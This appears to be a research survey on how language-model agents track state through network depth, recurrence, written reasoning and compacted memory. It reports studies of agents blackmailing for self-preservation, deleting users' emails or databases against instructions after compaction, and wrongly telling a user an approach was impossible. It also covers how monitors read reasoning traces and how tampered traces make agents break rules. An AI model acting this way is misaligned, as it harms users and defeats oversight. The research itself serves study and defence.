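The same structure can cause errors much sooner. Gemini 2.5 Flash read a story in which Fred takes the day off work, gets out his fishing pole and drives to the bank. It first gave advice on footwear for a river bank. When the user asked whether Fred would find a cash machine at this bank, it said this was highly likely. Based on experiments with another model, Gemma 2 9B, Mozer and colleagues argue that the meaning "river bank" forms only in the deeper layers, so the early layers can't use it when they process later words. Newer models are much less prone to this error.

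In *Recurrent Vision Language Models Solve the Shell Game*, Ye, Xu and colleagues (2026) appear to have found a model running out of layers to track a moving object. In the shell game, someone hides a ball under one of three identical cups and swaps the cups repeatedly. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B, which processes images as well as text, and trained probes to read the ball's position after each swap. The first layer where the probes could read the position moved up by one attention layer about every two swaps. The model has eight attention layers, and after about ten swaps no layer contained the position. The model scored 91.6% on games with ten swaps and 38% on games with 50, where guessing would give 33%.

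### Combining updates in parallel

The depth argument assumes that a model applies the updates one after another. Li and colleagues' 12-layer models handled sequences of about 100 rearrangements because each layer can double the number of updates covered by combining neighbours. A transformer can likewise determine whether a string of digits contains an odd number of 1s by checking pairs of digits, then groups of four, then groups of eight.

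With this shortcut, the required depth grows with the logarithm of the number of updates. According to Mozer and colleagues, William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved in 2025 that a number of layers proportional to $\log n$ is necessary and sufficient for recognizing regular languages, a broad class of patterns, in strings of length up to $n$. A 2024 proof by Erwan Fagnou and colleagues gives $\log n + 1$ layers for tracking entities through $n$ changes. Ten rounds of doubling cover 1,024 updates and twenty cover about a million, so depth alone would seldom be a problem for an agent.

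But these theorems show only that suitable weights exist, and training may not find them. Qwen3.5 has eight attention layers, which could cover 256 swaps if each layer doubled the number covered, but it used one layer for every two swaps.

How hard a problem is also depends on the kind of change. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) distinguishes four levels, which the warehouse can illustrate:

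- **Writing once:** the log gives the stock of a shelf as 12, and this never changes.
- **Overwriting:** a stocktake replaces the old figure with 9, whatever it was.
- **Updating from the old value:** a delivery adds 3 to the current figure.
- **Swapping:** two shelves exchange their contents.

Each level includes the ones before it. In theory, which levels a transformer can handle for sequences of any length depends on how precisely it calculates. Ordinary attention that calculates with a fixed number of digits is limited to the first level in the standard analysis and never gets past the second. An idealized transformer whose precision grows with the length of the text can handle exactly the first three levels, if a widely held conjecture about circuits is true.

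The researchers trained models with 275 million weights on sequences of 8 to 256 changes and tested them on sequences of up to 64,000. Transformers lost accuracy on longer sequences even at the first level. The loss began either immediately beyond the training range or at about ten times the training length, depending on how the model encoded positions. Transformers didn't fully learn swapping even within the training range.

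Much larger models have similar difficulties. The researchers tested Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, all released in 2026. All four did well on the first two levels, but their accuracy on the other two fell to chance once the input reached 10,000 to 64,000 tokens. An agent's transcript can easily be that long, though it would rarely contain thousands of changes to the same few values.

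### Which kinds of recurrence help

A recurrent connection feeds the result of one computation into a later one. Whether it removes the depth limit depends on where the result goes.

Looped transformers run the same layers several times over the whole text, which makes the network deeper without adding weights. But Mozer and colleagues point out that the state still moves upward with each update, so a fixed number of loops only postpones the limit. When Ye and colleagues ran all the layers of Qwen3.5 twice, the model scored 42% on the 50-swap games, little better than the ordinary model.

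A looped model can do better if it runs more loops on longer problems. In *What Makes Recurrence Generalize Across Lengths?* (2026), the best such model was trained on problems with 2 to 10 operations and solved 35.1% of problems with 20 to 40, while much larger fixed-depth transformers solved none. Success depended on details such as giving each operation a single token instead of several.

Linear recurrent layers pass a matrix from each token to the next within the same layer, so the state doesn't have to move upward. But the simplest versions can only add to the matrix or shrink it, and Mozer and colleagues note that they are no more powerful than an ordinary transformer. Gated DeltaNet, a newer design that Qwen3.5 uses in 24 of its layers, first multiplies the old matrix by

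$$\alpha\,(I - \beta\, k k^{\top}),$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix, $k$ is the current key with length 1, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are numbers that the network computes for each token. Leave $\alpha$ at 1. With $\beta = 1$, the layer erases whatever it had stored in the direction of $k$, so the next addition overwrites it. With $\beta = 2$, it reverses the sign in that direction. If $k = (1, -1)/\sqrt{2}$, then

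$$I - 2kk^{\top} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix},$$

which swaps two stored numbers. Qwen3.5 keeps $\beta$ between 0 and 1, so its layers can't do this exactly. In theory, a version that allows values up to 2 can track any system with finitely many states.

Learning to do so is harder in practice. In the experiments with four kinds of change, models with the wider range tracked swaps in sequences about ten times as long as those in training, while models with the narrower range failed as soon as sequences exceeded the training length. When Ye and colleagues widened the range in Qwen3.5, the model scored 98.8% on games with ten swaps but only 49% on games with 50. Models with the narrower range did better than expected on updates that depend on the old value. An earlier proof had ruled out some such tasks, but it assumed exact arithmetic, and the rounding in real computers helps.

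The most direct solution is to send the output of deep layers back to shallower ones at the next token. In *Recurrent Looped Transformer*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) built an eight-layer model whose upper layers receive their own final output from the previous token. They trained it on sequences of 32 operations that each swapped two of five objects or left them alone. At 256 operations, the best version gave the right final order 97% of the time, while an ordinary eight-layer transformer was right less than 1% of the time, no better than guessing. Removing the feedback reduced the new model to chance as well. Updating the feedback only once every four tokens lowered accuracy at 64 operations from 100% to 20%. However, when each operation could be any of the 120 possible rearrangements, no version did much better than chance, so feedback doesn't guarantee that a model learns the rule.

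Ye and colleagues changed Qwen3.5 in a similar way. Normally, an attention layer computes keys and values from its input. In the modified model, the layer recomputes them from its output after it finishes a group of video frames. The same layer can then use the ball's updated position when it processes later frames. After training on games with at most 30 swaps, the model scored 99% on games with 50 swaps and 84% on games with 100. Probes could decode the ball's position after the fourth attention layer throughout a 100-swap game.

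The researchers also tested whether the model uses this stored position. Halfway through one game, they replaced the modified keys and values with those from another game, and 98% of the later answers switched to fit the other game. When they replaced only those for the latest group of frames, 83% switched. Unlike the transformers in the earlier experiments, this model carries a current state forward, changes it at each step and bases its answers on it.

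Latent-reasoning models use feedback to think without writing. Zhang and colleagues describe Coconut, a 2024 design that feeds the model's last vector back as the next input instead of first turning it into a word, as a normal model would. Each step carries information from the top of the network to the bottom, much as written reasoning does. According to Mozer and colleagues, some models of this type can track state and others can't.

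Most feedback requires a model to process its training text in order, whereas transformers have succeeded in large part because they process it all at once. The model in *Pretraining Latent Information Feedback Transformers with Teacher Supervision* (2026) reduces this problem by learning from a recurrent teacher's internal states, which lets it train on all positions in parallel. After training on up to 16 rearrangements of five objects, it scored 96% on 32 rearrangements and 65% on 64.

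Carrying a state forward can also reduce a model's access to earlier events. On a general test of video understanding, the modified Qwen3.5 scored 1.8 points lower than the ordinary one after the same fine-tuning. It was up to 5.8 points better at questions about the situation after an action, but 7.7 points worse at questions about the order of events.

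## Reasoning at each step and notes kept from earlier steps

An ordinary transformer can send a result from its last layer back to its first only by writing it down. Suppose the warehouse agent writes "12, minus 5 sold, plus 3 delivered, leaves 10, so no order yet" before it acts. This may help the model make the right decision at that step. If the harness keeps the sentence in the transcript, the model can also use it in later steps.

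Written reasoning can help an agent choose its next action, and it can serve as a record for later steps. Researchers can separate these two roles. If the harness deletes the reasoning after each action, the agent can use it to choose that action but cannot read it later. If the agent stops reasoning but the harness keeps its old notes, the agent has only the record. The agent might also have acted the same way without writing anything, in which case the reasoning did not affect the action.

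### How writing extends a computation

Each new token starts another pass through the network, and that pass can use the tokens from earlier passes. The number of layers therefore limits only the work done between one token and the next. A model tracking 100 rearrangements of five objects can write down the order after each one, so no pass has to apply more than one rearrangement.

*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proves how much writing tokens before answering adds for transformers that have a fixed number of layers and round every result to a fixed number of digits. If such a model has to answer immediately, it can't determine whether most of the digits in an arbitrarily long string are 1s. If it first writes $T$ tokens, it can solve any problem that a circuit of $T$ logic gates can solve, provided that its vectors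 get slightly longer as the input grows. Roughly, it writes the output of one gate per token and looks up earlier outputs when a later gate needs them. For an input of length $n$, about $\log n$ tokens add almost nothing, but a number proportional to $n$ is enough to track the five objects.

These proofs rely on the written text as a record. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026), a survey of such results, describes how a transformer can simulate a computer with an unlimited memory tape. The tape doesn't fit into the network, so the model writes a log of every move. To find out what a place on the tape contains, it adds up the moves to work out where it is, finds the last time it was there, and reads what it wrote. Within one trace, then, each token is a record for the next pass. The proofs don't address whether the agent needs the trace after it has acted.

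Training may not find suitable weights, and the same caveat applies to the theorems about depth. Merrill and Sabharwal state it for their own proofs in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023).

Extra tokens can also help without containing any reasoning. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) reports that some large open models answer certain questions better when a row of dots or numbers separates the question from the answer. The effect varies. Qwen 3 480B rose from 43% to 47% on a task about the letters of a word but did not improve at addition. The extra tokens give the network more positions to compute at, but they can't pass a result from the last layer back to the first, because they are the same whatever the model has computed.

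### An agent that must keep track of locks

*Computation, Not Memory* (Mouseli and Moayedi, 2026) tested the two roles separately in a small simulated file system with three log files and a report, each locked or unlocked. The agent must move every unlocked log file to an archive without touching a locked file, and finish with the report locked. It issues one command per turn for up to eight turns.

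The first message lists every lock. After the agent's second, fourth and sixth commands, a background job toggles the lock on a random file and reports the file's name, but not whether it is now locked. If beta.log started unlocked and the job has toggled its lock once, it is locked. The agent can work this out from the events, which always stay in the prompt, or use a turn to check the file.

The researchers used two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B, which can reason before a command or give the command directly. When the models reasoned, the harness kept one of three records from earlier steps: only the commands, the commands with the short replies around them, or everything including the reasoning. The table shows what percentage of the agent's attempts to move or delete a file in the log folder targeted a locked file.

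| Condition | Qwen3-8B, 8 turns | Qwen3.5-9B, 8 turns | Qwen3-8B, 16 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reasoning, commands kept | 22.8 | 15.2 | 28.5 |
| Reasoning, only commands kept | 1.9 | 4.8 | 4.6 |
| Reasoning, replies kept | 2.3 | 3.7 | 4.8 |
| Reasoning, everything kept | 1.4 | 3.4 | 1.7 |

The information was available in every condition, so the agents without reasoning failed to use it. The agents that reasoned did well even when the harness deleted each reasoning trace before the next turn. They didn't need to carry their conclusions forward because they could work out the locks again from the events. Qwen3-8B completed the task in about 75% of episodes with reasoning and 44% without, so the agents that reasoned weren't avoiding violations by doing nothing.

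Keeping the reasoning from earlier turns made little difference to Qwen3-8B's violations in the short episodes, but it cut the reasoning the model wrote per turn from about 8,300 characters to about 3,600. The effect on Qwen3.5-9B's violations is less certain, but its task success rose from 53% to 65%, mainly because it locked the report more often. In the sixteen-turn episodes, which had seven toggles, keeping all the reasoning also lowered Qwen3-8B's violation rate from 4.6% to 1.7%.

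Losing track of changes explains few of the errors. Without reasoning, Qwen3-8B committed 112 violations on log files. In 106 of them, the last stated value was "locked" and no toggle had followed, so the correct state was available in plain text. Reasoning almost eliminated violations on files whose locks had never changed, so part of its benefit must come from connecting a known state to the rule.

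### When a note goes out of date

Old notes can partly replace current reasoning. Mouseli and Moayedi had each model choose the next command without reasoning for 400 saved decisions. Qwen3-8B committed about 5 violations per 100 decisions when the prompt contained only the earlier commands, and fewer than 2 when it contained the earlier replies or the full reasoning. For Qwen3.5-9B, the number fell from about 10 to about 1, partly because the model did less. With all its old reasoning in the prompt but no new reasoning, it safely moved log files only 24 times, compared with 67 when it reasoned afresh from the commands alone.

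The next test made the agent's earlier notes out of date. For each model, the researchers selected 75 situations in which an earlier reply had correctly described a file as unlocked. They continued each situation twice, once with a new announcement that the background job had toggled that file and once without. The toggle locked the file, so after the announcement the agent should have stopped trying to move it.

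With notes but no reasoning, Qwen3-8B moved the file in 36 cases when it was still unlocked and in 31 when it had just become locked. Removing the notes reduced the unsafe moves from 31 to 10, because the agent had been acting on information carried forward in them. With both reasoning and notes, it moved the file in 52 cases before it was locked and 21 just after. Qwen3.5-9B was more cautious. With reasoning and notes, it moved the newly locked file only once and checked the lock in 36 of the 75 cases.

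In all 21 of Qwen3-8B's remaining errors, the background job had toggled the same file earlier. The model concluded in its reasoning traces that the file was unlocked, even though 11 of them mentioned that the job had toggled it "again". It may have confused the two announcements. In a new run of the experiment, labelling each announcement with the command it followed reduced unsafe moves from 26 to 13. The labels had no clear effect without reasoning and changed little for Qwen3.5-9B.

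### What the reasoning has to contain

If the extra tokens alone helped, any text of the same length should help as well. Mouseli and Moayedi tested this by putting different texts before the next command for 400 saved prompts per model. The table shows how many attempts to move or delete a file targeted a locked one.

| Text before the command | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21 of 43 (49%) | 21 of 52 (40%) |
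| As many dots as the model's reasoning had tokens | 27 of 58 (47%) | 21 of 53 (40%) |
| Reasoning the model wrote in another episode | 23 of 28 (82%) | 10 of 25 (40%) |
| A correct table of every lock and location | 32 of 101 (32%) | 20 of 128 (16%) |
| The model's own reasoning for this prompt | 3 of 52 (6%) | 2 of 46 (4%) |

The dots did not help, and neither did fluent reasoning about a different episode. The correct table removed the need to track anything, and the models almost always answered correctly when asked whether a file was locked. But Qwen3-8B still targeted locked files in about a third of its attempts. The table also made it act more often and check less, so its total violations rose from 21 to 32.

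An agent can therefore have the correct state right before the command and still not use it well. The model's own reasoning also works out what to do about the state. However, the percentages come from few attempts. The researchers also didn't select any of the texts for containing a good plan, so the test doesn't show how much a table with explicit instructions would have helped.

### Swapping the reasoning

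Mouseli and Moayedi tested whether the model's action follows its reasoning trace or the events in the history. They made pairs of histories that differed only in whether one log file started out locked, and the file stayed locked or unlocked throughout. They had the model reason about each history, then swapped the two traces.

With its own reasoning, Qwen3-8B did not move the locked file in any of 114 pairs. When given reasoning from the history in which the file was unlocked, it moved the locked file in 43 of those pairs, and Qwen3.5-9B did so in 41 of 104. The correct fact was still in the prompt, but the models acted on the reasoning trace. Changing the history while keeping the trace the same changed the decision to move the file in at most two pairs.

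Changing only the words "locked" and "unlocked" in statements about the file had almost no effect on the action. One edited trace from Qwen3.5-9B listed alpha.log as unlocked but still contained the conclusion "don't touch", and the model left the file alone. The action seems to depend more on the conclusion or plan than on the individual fact.

In a harder version, the background job toggled the file's lock once, so the lock state in the first message was out of date. The table shows the number of pairs in which the model moved the file.

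| Reasoning | Qwen3-8B, file now locked | Qwen3-8B, file now unlocked | Qwen3.5-9B, file now locked | Qwen3.5-9B, file now unlocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17 of 122 | 4 of 122 | 98 of 303 | 13 of 303 |
| Its own | 4 of 122 | 37 of 122 | 7 of 303 | 12 of 303 |
| From the other history | 39 of 122 | 4 of 122 | 12 of 303 | 7 of 303 |

Without reasoning, both models tended to act on the outdated value. Reasoning corrected this in Qwen3-8B, and swapping the reasoning reversed its behaviour. Reasoning made Qwen3.5-9B much more cautious about locked files but no more willing to move unlocked ones, and swapping it changed little. So only the Qwen3-8B results are evidence that the action follows an updated state in the trace.

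### Asking about the state instead

An agent asked what it believes may give an outdated answer if it doesn't reason first. Mouseli and Moayedi asked models whether a file was locked and measured how well their answers separated locked files from unlocked ones, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Without reasoning, Qwen3-8B scored 0.99 when the lock had not been toggled since the prompt last gave its state. After an odd number of toggles, it scored 0.28, so it usually gave the outdated value. When it reasoned before answering in these cases, it scored 0.77. Qwen3.5-9B scored 0.56 after an odd number of toggles, with or without reasoning.

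Even a correct answer about the lock may reveal little about the next command. The researchers used activation patching to find where in the prompt each output got its information. For Qwen3-8B's command, patching the history, except the word that gave the lock's state, recovered up to 57% of the difference between the locked and unlocked versions. For its answer to the question, patching the same positions recovered at most 19%, while patching the question's tokens recovered up to 72%. The question partly creates the computation it is meant to measure, much as repeated questions in a guessing game can prompt a new choice of secret.

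A related test showed the same gap between what a probe can read and what the model uses. A probe in Qwen3-8B's later layers identified the lock with a score of 0.98 or more, but patching along the probe's direction recovered at most 2% of the effect on the model's answer about the lock.

### When old reasoning is worth keeping

"Computation, not memory" describes the eight-turn episodes well, but the experiment made it easy for the agent to do without its earlier reasoning. The full history always stayed in the prompt, so the agent could find the same information there. Both models are small and come from one developer. The reasoning agent also used thousands of extra tokens of computation, while the direct agent wrote only a command. The dots matched the number of tokens, but they didn't let the model build on results it had already written, so the study can't separate the benefit of more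 computation from that of better content.

In larger tasks, the value of old reasoning depends on what else the agent can consult. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *When Can Agents Forget Their Reasoning?*, tested agents based on DeepSeek V4 Flash. In saved situations, an agent with its full history scored 0.872. It scored the same with only its latest reasoning, but 0.760 without the latest reasoning and 0.675 without any. Once the agent had written the relevant code to disk, deleting the reasoning after that point made no difference. In another test, the researchers hid an error message that the agent had already seen, and the agent ran the command again to get it back. Wang and colleagues conclude that old reasoning matters most while it is the only reliable place where a plan or conclusion exists. (What happens when agents move such information into files and summaries is a question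 about memory outside the model.)

Models also differ greatly in how much their performance drops when their earlier reasoning is deleted. Li, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Deletion Sensitivity Is a Property of the Model*, tested eight open models on tasks in which a user makes several requests and the model calls software to carry them out. The researchers deleted the reasoning from earlier requests but kept the calls, their results and the reasoning for the current request. Qwen3-8B succeeded 34.4% of the time with its earlier reasoning and 34.9% without it. Baichuan-M2-32B fell from 51.8% to 0.5%. Size doesn't explain the difference, because the success rates of two other models with 32 billion weights hardly changed.

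A model can succeed just as often while doing more work. In one task, Qwen3-8B succeeded both with and without its old reasoning, but it needed 6 calls with it and 410 without it. Baichuan often stopped instead. Qwen3's standard prompt format removes earlier reasoning, so the model may be better prepared to work without it, but the experiment didn't test this.

Other results are mixed. *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026) found that keeping old reasoning improved Qwen3-8B by about 3 to 5% on the same benchmark. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) reports that keeping reasoning also helped MiniMax's own model, especially in long searches and software engineering. However, *Can Large Language Models Extend Their Agentic Capabilities to Goal Pursuit* (2026) found that in conversations, Qwen3.8-Flash had lower average scores on three of four measures when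 it kept its reasoning, including the donations it persuaded people to make. Neither always keeping nor always deleting reasoning would suit all of these models and tasks.

### Reasoning that causes an action and reasoning that accompanies it

Researchers often call a trace faithful if it reflects how the model reached its decision. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026), a study of models that control robots, distinguishes two standards. The weaker one can be checked by examining the traces alone, for instance to see whether they fit the actions. Under the stronger one, the trace must causally link what the model observes to what it does, so changing the trace should change the action. Mouseli and Moayedi's swaps test this link directly.

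Traces in other tasks can fail such a test. *Project Ariadne* (2026) forced an agent's reasoning about global warming to begin by denying that humans cause climate change, but the final answer stayed almost the same. The study describes the trace as a justification after the fact. The difference from the lock task makes sense because the model could have learned the answer about climate change in training, but not whether beta.log is locked in this episode. I expect traces to matter more when the answer has to be worked out from new events, but one example of each kind isn't enough to establish this.

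Individual sentences may matter even less than the trace as a whole. *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025) slightly changes the numbers in a reasoning step and calls the step "decorative" if this has minimal effect on the answer. *Thought Branches* (2025) examines scenarios in which an agent can resort to blackmail and sometimes writes that it wants to preserve itself. The researchers had the model rewrite the rest of its reasoning many times from different points, and found that the statements about self-preservation had little influence on whether it chose blackmail. A stated motive can therefore explain an action poorly even if other parts of the trace help cause that action.

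*Thought Branches* also reports that inserting text the model would not have written had small and unstable effects compared with having the model generate alternatives itself, which is a reason for caution about edited traces. This is less of a problem for Mouseli and Moayedi, whose swapped traces came from the same model and nearly identical histories, but in the harder pairs the model still had to continue from reasoning that contradicted its prompt.

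*Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (2026) finds that agents generally carry out the decisions they state but often draw the wrong conclusion from their own reasoning. Qwen3-8B's 21 errors with outdated notes fit this pattern. The relevant event was in the traces, but the model drew the wrong conclusion and acted on it.

### What people can learn by reading traces

Reading traces is useful to overseers because a model can perform only a limited number of consecutive operations between two written tokens. If a task needs more, some of the intermediate results have to appear in the text. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, measure the longest chain of basic operations, such as adding two numbers, that a model can perform without passing through a readable step. For Google's Gemma 3 models, this chain is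 at most 4,490 operations in the smallest version and 11,662 in the largest. In a standard transformer, its length grows only with the logarithm of the text's length. Recurrent layers can add operations at every token, and feeding vectors back instead of words can make the unreadable chain much longer.

*An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) proposes that developers report a similar measure before they train a model. It counts written tokens as readable only if their meaning comes from training on human-readable material. By this measure, depth has grown slowly in open models, although designs that reason in vectors could change that quickly. The paper also quotes OpenAI's chief scientist as putting the depth of the company's frontier models within a factor of two of GPT-4's. By design, the measure excludes ordinary later training, which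 can make the text harder to understand without changing the depth.

A low depth limits how much a model can work out without writing it down, but a dangerous decision may need very little reasoning. *Mind the GAP* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment by Yanda Chen and colleagues in which models mentioned the hints they had used in fewer than 20% of cases. Using a hint requires no long calculation, so a low depth doesn't force the model to write it down. *Mind the GAP* also looks for traces that mention a risk shortly before the agent makes a forbidden call. An overseer who treats the mention of a risk as a sign of caution would miss such cases.

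In the lock task, a monitor could have caught many errors before the command ran by comparing the conclusion in the trace with the lock computed from the events. Reading the trace alone would often not have been enough, because a wrong conclusion can follow a plausible account of the history. Mouseli and Moayedi did not test a monitor, but their swaps show that anyone who can alter an agent's reasoning may be able to make it break a rule while the correct facts remain in its prompt.

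## Memory outside the model

The warehouse agent can recalculate its stock count only while the prompt contains the log of sales and deliveries. After a few hundred steps, the log may no longer fit. Even if it fits, sending all of it with every call is expensive, and models tend to reason worse over very long inputs. The agent then has to work from a shorter record.

### Five kinds of record

| Record | Who writes it | When the model reads it | What it loses |
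|---|---|---|---|
| Full transcript | The harness, automatically | At every call, while it fits | Little, except reasoning that the interface drops |
| Running summary (compaction) | Usually the model, when the harness asks for it | At every call after compaction | Whatever seemed unimportant at the time, and the original wording |
| Structured task record, such as a checklist | The harness or the model, in fixed fields | Usually at every call | Anything that has no field |
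| Retrieval store | A model or program that extracts items from the history | When a search returns an item | Items that nobody extracted or that the search misses |
| Files the agent edits | The agent, through its tools | When the agent opens them | Anything the agent didn't write down |

Most agents combine several forms of external memory. For example, a programming agent may work from a summary and its project files while the harness keeps the full transcript on disk.

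Two systems introduced much of this design in 2023. In Generative Agents, by Joon Sung Park and colleagues, simulated characters kept a log of their experiences in plain language, searched it for relevant entries and condensed it into more general reflections. MemGPT, by Charles Packer and colleagues, moved text between the context window and outside storage. *Beyond Memory* (2026) compares this to how an operating system manages a computer's memory.

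Leading programming agents now rely mainly on compaction. *Context Compaction Theory* (Tirmazi, Bishop et al., 2026) describes how it works in Codex, whose source code is public. When the conversation passes a set length, Codex sends all of it to the model with a fixed request for a summary, and the summary replaces the conversation. Claude Code first tries steps that need less computation, such as shortening large tool outputs. According to *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), Google's programming agent, Gemini CLI, has the model check whether the summary lost anything critical. *TraceLab* (2026) found compaction in 18.4% of the Codex sessions it examined and 4.5% of the Claude sessions.

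The next compaction usually works from the previous summary plus whatever has happened since, so errors can build up, as Codex warns its users. Writing a fresh summary from the full history before every call would avoid this, but Tirmazi and colleagues estimate that with 800,000 tokens of history and Claude Fable 5, each summary would cost $13 and take about 26 minutes. *CliffCompaction* (Nguyen, Cho and colleagues, 2026) describes a cheaper method, in which the harness discards earlier summaries and compacts only original text. This cut costs by up to half without lowering scores on a set of command-line tasks.

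### What a summary can leave out

Suppose a programming agent has spent 300 steps moving the warehouse's stock program to a new database. Compaction reduces the transcript to one page with the goal, the files already converted, the failing tests and the next steps. The page leaves out three facts:

- At step 12, the user told the agent not to delete the old database until the user had checked the new one.
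- At step 40, a test failed because of a typing error, which the agent fixed at step 41.
- At step 140, the agent printed a file called orders.py and saw which database columns it uses.

The typing error doesn't affect the agent's remaining work. Omitting the columns adds one step, because the agent has to open orders.py again when it needs them at step 305. At step 320 the agent deletes the old database while tidying up, which it would not have done if it still had the full transcript.

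This suggests a definition. Let $h$ be the history before compaction, $C(h)$ the summary, and $k$ everything that has happened since. Let $Q^*(h,k,a)$ be the expected result of taking action $a$ at that point and making the best possible choices afterwards. A summary $c$ is sufficient for acting if, for every $k$ that may follow, there is a single action $a$ such that

$$Q^*(h,k,a) = \max_{a'} Q^*(h,k,a') \quad \text{for every } h \text{ with } C(h) = c.$$

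An agent that reads only $c$ and $k$ can then do as well as one with the full history. The page fails this test because it could also have come from a history in which the user never mentioned the old database. Deleting the database would be the best action after that history, but it would be wrong after the real one.

Omitting orders.py also breaks the strict definition, but the agent only has to open a file to make up for it. Asking the user before deleting the database would take little effort too, so a very cautious agent could manage with the page, but nothing on the page gives it a reason to ask. In practice, a summary has to either contain the facts that later actions depend on or lead the agent to look for them.

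Whoever writes the summary doesn't know what the agent will need later. Tirmazi and colleagues compare the summary to a message from someone who has read the history to someone who hasn't. They prove that the shortest adequate summary is as long as the shortest message that would let the recipient answer any of the possible later questions. This can be very long. For example, if the agent may have to say whether the program uses any package that turns out to be unsafe, the summary must in effect list every package the program uses.

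They also tested Anthropic's compaction service with Claude Opus 4.8 on a list of 15,000 web addresses. The instructions said every later question would be whether a given address was on the list. After compaction, the model was wrong 50.5 to 55.5% of the time, no better than guessing, compared with 2% when it had the full list. A Bloom filter of the same size, a standard data structure for such questions, would be wrong about a third of the time. Few real tasks require remembering thousands of arbitrary items, but the test shows that a model may not find an efficient way to store information even when it knows the questions in advance.

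### Rules and decisions that disappear

In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested an omission much like the one at step 12. A user asked an agent based on gpt-oss-120b, an open model, to suggest emails to delete but not to act until told to. In 100 sessions, the agent deleted nothing before compaction. After compaction, the user told it to continue but did not approve any deletions. The agent deleted emails in 30 sessions, and in 28 of those the summary had omitted the restriction. When the user repeated the restriction after compaction, the agent still deleted emails in 13 sessions, so it sometimes ignored a rule it could read.

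The compaction methods that Wang and colleagues tested kept an average of 17% of such restrictions across chat, tool use and research. A separate program that extracted restrictions from the conversation and added them to the summary kept over 90%.

Ordinary benchmarks can miss this loss. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026), agents reproduced research papers, rebuilt programs and trained small models. Compacting earlier and more often did not measurably change the scores of Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.4. The agents could reread their work on disk, but the rules existed only in the prompt. On the program-building tasks, about one of the three rules against cheating was missing after the first compaction, and about two by the tenth. In records of real users' sessions, compaction dropped instructions on how to work or what to leave alone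 about six times as often as descriptions of what to build.

*What to Keep, What to Forget* (2026) predicts that errors grow faster and faster as irreversible summaries accumulate, but does not test this. In Salle and colleagues' study, the loss of rules slowed instead, although they counted missing rules rather than errors in the work.

An agent can also lose its own decisions. In *Wait...what was I doing?*, Woolford and Suzuki (2026) examine a session in which an agent based on Qwen3.8-27B, a small open model, had to remove stray line breaks from text copied from the terminal program Pi. Over 333 log entries, the agent worked out how to change Pi's copy function. Compaction occurred before it had written any of the code, and afterwards the agent built a workaround and told the user that the original approach was impossible.

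The researchers repeatedly restarted the session from just before the compaction. The agent kept to its plan in all 15 runs without compaction, in 13 of 35 with Pi's ordinary summary, and in 24 of 35 with Woolford's method. Woolford's method keeps all the user's messages and the agent's visible text word for word, removes tool outputs and reasoning, and lets the agent search the old log.

The agent had stated its decision only in its reasoning, yet a version of Woolford's method that could not search the reasoning still preserved the plan in 40 of 70 runs. Messages after the decision apparently contained some of it. With GPT-6.1 Terra, a larger commercial model, the same version preserved the plan in 14 of 20 runs, while Pi's summary preserved it in none. These results come from a single case, and Woolford designed the method that did best.

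The agent could have worked out the plan again, because Pi's code had not changed. Across the compaction methods, the agent kept to the plan in 86% of the runs where it already had the plan in mind when it reread the main file, and in 44% of the runs where it did not. An agent may lose a fact that it could in theory recover, if recovering it requires repeating a difficult judgement.

### Full history, summary or retrieval

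Shortening the history can also improve results. In *Less Context, Better Agents*, Lodha, Pahlavikhah Varnosfaderani and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 enter hotel bills into Microsoft's accounting software, one line at a time, until the amounts matched the total. They ran 50 tasks five times with each kind of history.

| What the model received | Bills completed | Tokens used |
|---|---|---|
| Full history | 71.0% | 1.48 million |
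| Last five tool calls | 79.0% | 0.54 million |
| Last five tool calls and a summary of earlier ones | 91.6% | 0.55 million |

Each reply from the software contained a long description of the current form, so older replies were mostly out of date. The software also stored the entries already made. These conditions suited short records particularly well, so the result may not carry over to tasks where an early message still matters.

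Summaries may not be worth the extra effort in some programming tasks. *The Complexity Trap* (Lindenbauer, Slinko and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repairs. Hiding old tool outputs cost half as much as keeping everything and solved about as many problems as summaries did. By contrast, *ReSum* (2025) found that search agents did better with summaries than with their full history. But the full-history agents had to stop when their context window was full, so their lower scores partly reflect less time to search.

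Saving everything to a file doesn't ensure that an agent benefits from it. Salle and colleagues gave agents a summary of the old conversation and the location of a full copy. On the paper-reproduction tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 scored about the same as with the summary alone, while GPT-5.3-Codex's score fell from 0.38 to about 0.24. The size of that drop is uncertain because the tasks covered only three papers, with two runs per task.

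*How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* by Zhang, Kweon and Han (2026) found that retrieval worked poorly as the only record of a project. The agent received a plan for a purchasing project, with steps such as requesting offers and choosing a supplier. Over 44 turns, a scripted user asked for steps out of order, cancelled one, changed what some steps depended on and mentioned finished steps again. The agent had to carry out each permitted step once and repeat it only if the user clearly asked.

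When Qwen3-235B was given only retrieved items and the last two exchanges instead of the full conversation, it succeeded in at most 2% of episodes, mostly because it left out steps. A search finds text that resembles the current request, but whether a step is allowed can depend on a cancellation made many turns earlier in different words. Retrieval memories also failed at Hangman, because the secret word was never in the store. When the full transcript was kept, adding items retrieved by simple similarity search raised success on ten-step projects from 38% to 67%.

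### How far a record should steer the agent

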